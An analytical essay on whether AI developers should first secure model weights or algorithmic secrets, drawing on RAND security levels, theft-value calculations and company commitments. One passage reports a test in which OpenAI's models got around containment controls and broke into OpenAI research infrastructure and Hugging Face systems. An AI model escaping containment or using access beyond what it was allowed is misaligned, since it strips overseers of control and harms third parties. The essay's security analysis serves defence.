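Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it starts using an AI researcher that makes its research five times faster. Over the next six months, it makes 30 months of ordinary progress, while a rival with the same number of staff but without one makes six. The leader is then 30 months of ordinary progress ahead.

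| Thief's compute | Stolen researcher, used for a year | All secrets, stolen when the researcher starts work | All secrets, stolen six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 5 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| Half of the leader's | 24 months | 6 months | 30 months |

For the thief with half the leader's compute, the weights are worth four times as much as the secrets on the first day. After about four and a half months, the secrets are worth more because the leader's researcher has produced so many new ones. For the thief with a tenth of the compute, the secrets are worth slightly more from the start.

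These figures overstate the value of the secrets because they assume that the thief can steal and use all of them. A thief that could use only a third would get about 10 months of progress from the later theft instead of 30. It would also need to train a new model before it got most of the benefit from the secrets, while it could put the stolen AI researcher to work right away.

### Greenblatt's ordering

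Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, also expects weights to become critical before secrets. He thinks that once AI makes AI research ten times as fast, a developer will need security strong enough that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would probably (80–90%) not succeed within two years. Soon after that, he expects the developer to need equally strong protection for its secrets.

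Greenblatt strongly favours state-proof security if AI research as a whole speeds up tenfold. If only research labour increases tenfold, other bottlenecks might keep the speedup well below tenfold, and he thinks state-proof security might not be the most important thing. He would still want it, because that much extra labour would be extraordinary.

Greenblatt's ordering is compatible with Aschenbrenner's because Aschenbrenner's concerned the years before an automated researcher exists, while Greenblatt's applies once one is working. The comparison above supports Greenblatt's ordering for a well-equipped state, but not for a company with a tenth of the leader's chips.

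Greenblatt also wants developers to prevent unauthorised use of a model on their own computers, for example by a foreign government doing weapons research. An intruder who could use the model this way would not need to copy the weights or own any chips. That would remove most of the limits on what a thief could gain from an automated researcher, at least until the developer noticed.

### Has AI sped up AI research yet?

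*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, notes that AI systems have become increasingly important to research at leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation is coming. Evidence from 2026 suggests it hasn't arrived, but companies differ on how much AI already helps.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development from end to end, though AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did roughly three quarters of the work or more rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but around 88%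 of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

It may seem odd that AI could write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up its research. But the total gain depends on how much of the work AI speeds up:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

Here f is the share of research time that a task takes, and k is how many times faster AI makes that task. If coding took 30% of the time and AI made it ten times as fast, research as a whole would be only 1.37 times as fast. The speedup would be even smaller if researchers spent some of the saved time checking the AI's code or waiting for experiments.

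Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more positive in an interview published on November 29. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent progress and faster releases. Google had launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes AI systems helping researchers design models, adjust settings, produce training data and find faults, but notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the compute for developing the next Gemini models.

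The interview and the October finding don't necessarily conflict. A company can release four versions of a model in five weeks without discovering new techniques any faster, and AI can be a major factor in progress that continues at roughly its old speed. Kavukcuoglu's remarks are less useful than a measurement because "a major factor" could mean a 1.2x speed-up or a 3x one.

The largest estimate is for Anthropic, from an assessment that the company commissioned and METR published in November. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) summarises it. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have done in two. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, but with substantial uncertainty. If these estimates are right, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.8,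 depending on how one divides the credit.

That would put Anthropic roughly where *AI 2027* had OpenBrain in 2026, with a multiplier between 1.5 and 2. The two measures aren't quite the same, because benchmark scores also improve with more compute, while the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithms. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen much faster since February, but outsiders can't separate AI's contribution from that of larger training runs.

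Outsiders can't check METR's estimate well either, because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The stated reason was that this evidence might help other companies develop similar techniques. Anthropic therefore seems to treat its methods of using AI for research as algorithmic secrets. Someone who stole only the weights would have to work out those methods, and might at first get a much smaller speed-up than Anthropic does.

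These findings imply different dates for when value shifts from secrets towards weights. By the formula above, a thief with half the leader's compute gains more from a year's use of a stolen AI researcher than from a six-month lead in secrets once the multiplier exceeds 2. For a thief with a tenth of the leader's compute, the multiplier must exceed 6.

| Evidence | Multiplier | Gain in a year with a tenth of the compute | Gain in a year with half the compute |
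|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | close to 1 | almost none | almost none |
| METR on Anthropic, November 2026 | 1.7–1.8 | about 1 month | 4–5 months |
| Banerjee's hypothetical model | 5 | 5 months | 24 months |

If Google DeepMind's finding is typical, the shift hasn't begun and Aschenbrenner's case for protecting secrets first still holds. If METR's estimate is closer, a national project with half of Anthropic's compute would already gain nearly as much research progress from the weights as from six months of secrets, but a lone company with a tenth of the compute would still be far better off with the secrets. In either case, a rival that can already use a released model for its research would gain little extra research progress by stealing its weights, so the shift will come first for models that developers keep in-house.

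## What should a developer protect first?

Knowing which asset is worth more to a thief doesn't tell a developer where to spend its security budget. That also depends on how much a security measure lowers the chance of a theft, and at what cost. The expected loss that a measure prevents is

(p₀ − p₁) × L

where p₀ is the chance of theft without the measure, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is the loss if the theft happens.

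Suppose a developer would lose $100 million if someone stole its secrets and $60 million if someone stole its weights. A thief has one practical way to get the weights and three separate ways to get the secrets, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the three routes to the secrets works is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. For $5 million, the developer can cut the chance of success for any one route to 10%.

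Spending $5 million on securing the weights prevents $12 million of expected loss. Spending the same amount on one of the three routes to the secrets prevents only about $10 million, even though the secrets are worth more, because it still leaves a 56% chance that they are stolen. Securing all three routes would cost $15 million and prevent about $39 million, slightly more per dollar than securing the weights. Partial protection therefore tends to be worse value for secrets than for weights.

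The drawbacks of a security measure include any slowdown in research, which can matter much more than the cost of equipment. For a dangerous model, L should also include harm to the public.

### A large file and a small idea

A developer can limit its weights to a few places. RAND's 2024 standard for the second level of weight security already requires developers to store weights only on servers, not laptops, which rules out many ways of stealing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate algorithmic secrets so completely, because researchers need them for their daily work. They also found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. The idea behind the Transformer, for example, could have leaked in an overheard phone call.

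In the *AI 2027* security forecast, Dean writes that stealing a frontier model means copying about 2 terabytes, while a single kilobyte could hold a tenth of the most useful material a developer had produced in the past month. Dean calls this a roughly millionfold difference, but the two figures differ by a factor of 2 billion.

If a developer could limit unexplained traffic out of a data centre to 1 gigabyte a day, copying 2 terabytes of model weights would take five and a half years, by which time the model would be worth very little. A thief could still copy a one-kilobyte description of an algorithmic secret in less than a tenth of a second.

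In Dean's forecast, about 1,000 employees of a leading American developer have fairly broad access to its secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. Dean starts by assuming that about 0.5% of such people are spies or are leaking under pressure, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one leaker among n people is 1 − 0.995<sup>n</sup>.

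| People with access | Expected number of leakers | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 30 | 0.15 | 14% |

Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough. Under this formula, limiting access to 30 people would greatly reduce the risk. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because a foreign government would concentrate on those 30.

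Some algorithmic secrets, such as the code for a whole training system or the results of thousands of experiments, are more like weights because nobody can memorise them. A developer can guard them as files on its servers.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic secrets (Brass-Gershovich et al.) lists 44 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get at the secrets, in nine categories. It takes 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and adds six, mainly because people can pass on ideas by talking. The 20 experts RAND consulted worried most about spies and careless employees. They also thought that even amateurs could use several of the vectors, because these depend on the developer's own mistakes.

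Only one of the 20 had expertise in AI research, while most of the others specialised in security. The study is therefore better evidence about how secrets leak than about which ones matter.

RAND sets five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which match its weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5).

| Level | Strongest attack it should probably stop | Effect on work if applied to secrets |
|---|---|---|
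| 1 | One person, several days, $1,000 | Hardly any |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Little |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider | Noticeable |
| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Major, with limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Severe, with work only at approved sites |

The fifth level is less certain than the others, because RAND requires only a plausible claim that it would stop most attacks of that size.

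A developer can choose different security levels for its weights and its secrets. RAND's example is a company that has WSL4 for its weights but ISL2 for its secrets, because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. The opposite choice doesn't really fit the framework, because each insight level adds measures to the weight level with the same number. A company with ISL4 would therefore need WSL4 as well. This makes sense because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a developer that puts secrets first still needs to protect its weights.

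The experts largely agreed about the first two levels and about dividing sensitive knowledge among separate groups of staff. They disagreed about measures that would seriously slow research. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be a heavy burden, but they differed on whether the protection would be worth it for a particular company. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also questioned some of the more elaborate protections for buildings, which most experts from intelligence work thought essential.

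### Secrets now or weights now?

The best argument for protecting secrets first is that developers are already inventing the techniques for their future models, and nobody can take back an idea once it has leaked. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner concluded that secrets would need the highest level of security years before weights did. He also thought companies could keep their secrets, citing quantitative trading firms. People had told him that an employee could give away such a firm's advantage in an hour's conversation, yet these firms stay ahead.

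But unlike trading firms, AI companies usually have to sell a product that shows competitors what is possible. Reinforcement learning was one of the approaches Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect in 2024, but DeepSeek published a working recipe for reasoning models four months after OpenAI announced o1. Better security at OpenAI might have kept the method secret until the announcement, but probably not for long afterwards.

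Most secrets also lose their value quickly, so a leak that can't be undone may still stop mattering within a year. Security that takes two years to build will mainly protect discoveries the company hasn't made yet. That is a good reason to start building it if AI is about to speed up those discoveries, but it doesn't justify rushing to protect last year's techniques.

The case for protecting weights first is that securing them takes a long time. Aschenbrenner himself expected it to take many years, because it would require new hardware and very different computing clusters. Dean estimated that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to get from WSL3 to WSL5. A developer that waits until it has a model worth spending a billion dollars to steal will start too late to protect it.

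Anthropic's dates suggest that there may be little time to strengthen security. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its largest security goal, a major strengthening of internal security, has a target date of July 1, 2027. The company expects to have met most of its goals by the time such systems arrive, but on these dates, this one could be met several months too late.

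A developer that starts early could build the wrong defences, or spend heavily to guard a model that an open-weight release soon makes worthless. But secure buildings and vetted staff can protect later models too, and many of the same measures also protect algorithmic secrets. RAND advises companies that may need the higher insight levels to start early on the same slow work.

Aschenbrenner's two claims are compatible because secrets may need to be secure by an earlier date, even though work on protecting weights has to begin sooner. A developer could reasonably limit access to its most important new techniques this month and start designing a secure data centre at the same time.

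### Unreleased models before released ones

Developers could also prioritize unreleased models, since a thief can't buy or download a substitute for one. These models should also be easier to guard, because a developer can keep one in a few places and give few people access, while a model on sale has to answer requests from the internet. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weights, as saying there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights.

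But most models are soon released, and theft of a released model can still be dangerous because the thief can run it without its safeguards. Release therefore justifies lowering a model's priority only if paying customers can already get most of what a thief would want.

Keeping a model in-house doesn't guarantee that it stays isolated, either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a test in which the company's models got around the controls meant to contain them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent that can do that might also reach secrets that a developer hides from most of its staff. RAND's report describes a more ordinary version of this problem, in which an AI coding assistant shows an employee material they don't have permission to see.

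### How much security is too much?

A developer could decide against extreme protection for either asset. Open-weight models and independent discovery limit the damage many thefts can do, and very strict security might drive away the people whose work makes the company valuable. AI Frontiers quotes Dean Ball, a policy researcher, who thought that top engineers would sooner join a start-up than move to rural North Dakota. By some counts, nearly half of the best AI researchers come from China, which would make government background checks difficult.

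Nevo replied that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, since most people at an AI company don't need direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. This is a good answer for weights but a weaker one for secrets, because researchers can improve a model without being able to copy its weights, but they can hardly improve it without knowing what their colleagues have tried. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect strict security to interfere with research more when it protects secrets than when it protects weights.

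Top-level protection may also be unattainable for a private company. A security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme on security if this were its highest priority. Getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated environments to measure how much they would slow its work, and planned to run some models in such environments soon. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the original plan also included physical security to match, but the company put most of its effort into the prototypes.

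This is a reason to be modest about level 5, but it doesn't justify weak security. By RAND's estimate, the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires level 5. To steal from a developer with WSL4, a country would have to use one of that handful. China might well decide that a frontier model was worth it, but criminals and most other governments couldn't carry out such an operation.

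It is harder to decide how much of a slowdown in research to accept. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would do better with 90% of its usual algorithmic progress than with full progress that rivals steal immediately. But the acceptable slowdown depends on how much would leak.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead of a foreign rival, and new security measures slow the leader's research by 10%. After a year, the leader has lost 1.2 months, or a fifth of its lead. The measures are justified over that year only if leaks would otherwise have reduced the lead by more than that. Over two years, they must prevent leaks that would have reduced it by more than two fifths. A 30% slowdown would remove three fifths of the lead in the first year alone, so it would make sense only if the rival could otherwise steal most of what the leader knew.

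A single company has even less reason to accept the delay, because its domestic competitors would keep working at full speed. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, since every company might benefit if all of them slowed down a little, but none wants to slow down alone.

### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, separates the company's own plans from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For all developers, it recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 for models that could automate AI research, or that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. These recommendations concern the theft of weights, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if competitors don't. It does promise to maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which aim to stop most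 attackers from stealing weights.

The recommendation for automated research applies once AI progress has doubled in speed and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. If METR's November estimate is right, Anthropic is already at or near that point, so the gap between what it recommends and what it has promised matters much more.

Anthropic has written less about secrets. Its non-binding plans for ASL-3, outlined in October 2024 and still published (Anthropic, 2026), included limits on staff access to "training techniques and hyperparameters" (a model's training settings). In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider working for a state, from the threats its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. This exclusion leaves a larger gap in protection for secrets than for weights, because an insider can memorise an idea. The company's goal for July 2027 covers attacks on model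 training as well as on weights, so it may help protect secrets too.

OpenAI also puts more emphasis on weights. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, lists model weights, training data and customer data among its critical assets. The framework describes specific protections for the weights of unreleased models but doesn't name algorithmic secrets. Some of its general measures, such as screening staff and watching for unusual activity, would also protect those secrets.

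OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous ability, even if the company does not plan to release it. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI should say which attackers it expects to withstand and have a plan for reaching level 5. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was revising the framework again.

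Google DeepMind has used its own security scale, from 0 to 4. According to Aschenbrenner, the company put itself at level 0 in 2024, although he thought it perhaps had the best security of any AI lab. That shows how weak security was across the industry at the time, but the rating is too old to describe the company's security today.

The emphasis on weights is mostly reasonable. These policies exist mainly to prevent disasters, and a company already has a strong commercial reason to keep its training methods from competitors. It has less reason to prevent a stolen model from harming the public, so a public commitment adds more protection for weights than for training methods. The exception is a secret technique that would make freely available models more dangerous. Competitors might not care about it, so commercial interest alone may not protect it.

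Regulation could also solve the problem of companies not wanting to slow down alone. In 2026, OpenAI asked governments to require AI developers, users, and the companies that run the developers' models to secure the systems they control. Anthropic wants independent bodies to decide whether each frontier developer has made a good enough case for its safety, and it wants countries to coordinate their rules. If all domestic developers had to meet the same standard, none would lose ground to the others by meeting it, though foreign rivals could still gain.

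### A suggested order

Every developer should have level 2 security for both weights and secrets, since it costs little and stops the easiest thefts. RAND lets developers decide which assets need more. The order below is a judgement for a leading developer that faces theft by capable states and wants to prevent harm to the public as well as its own losses. A company that cared only about profit would rank its experimental records and new methods higher.

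| Asset | Priority | Level to aim for | When to relax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research | Highest | WSL4 now, with work towards WSL5 | When rivals have an equivalent |
| Any model with dangerous abilities that open-weight models lack | Very high, even after release | WSL4 | When an open-weight model has the same abilities |
| Cheap technique that would make public models more dangerous | Very high | ISL4, with as few people as possible | When others have published it |
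| Full training code and experimental records | High | ISL3, guarded on servers like weights | Gradually, as the results become outdated |
| Major new method, such as reasoning training before o1 | High, but often only for months | ISL3, with details limited to dozens of people | When a release or paper gives it away |
| Other unreleased models | Medium | WSL3 | After release, if customers can get most of the benefit |
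| Small improvements to training | Low | ISL2 | Within months |
| Released model with a close open-weight substitute | Low | WSL2 | When newer models replace it |
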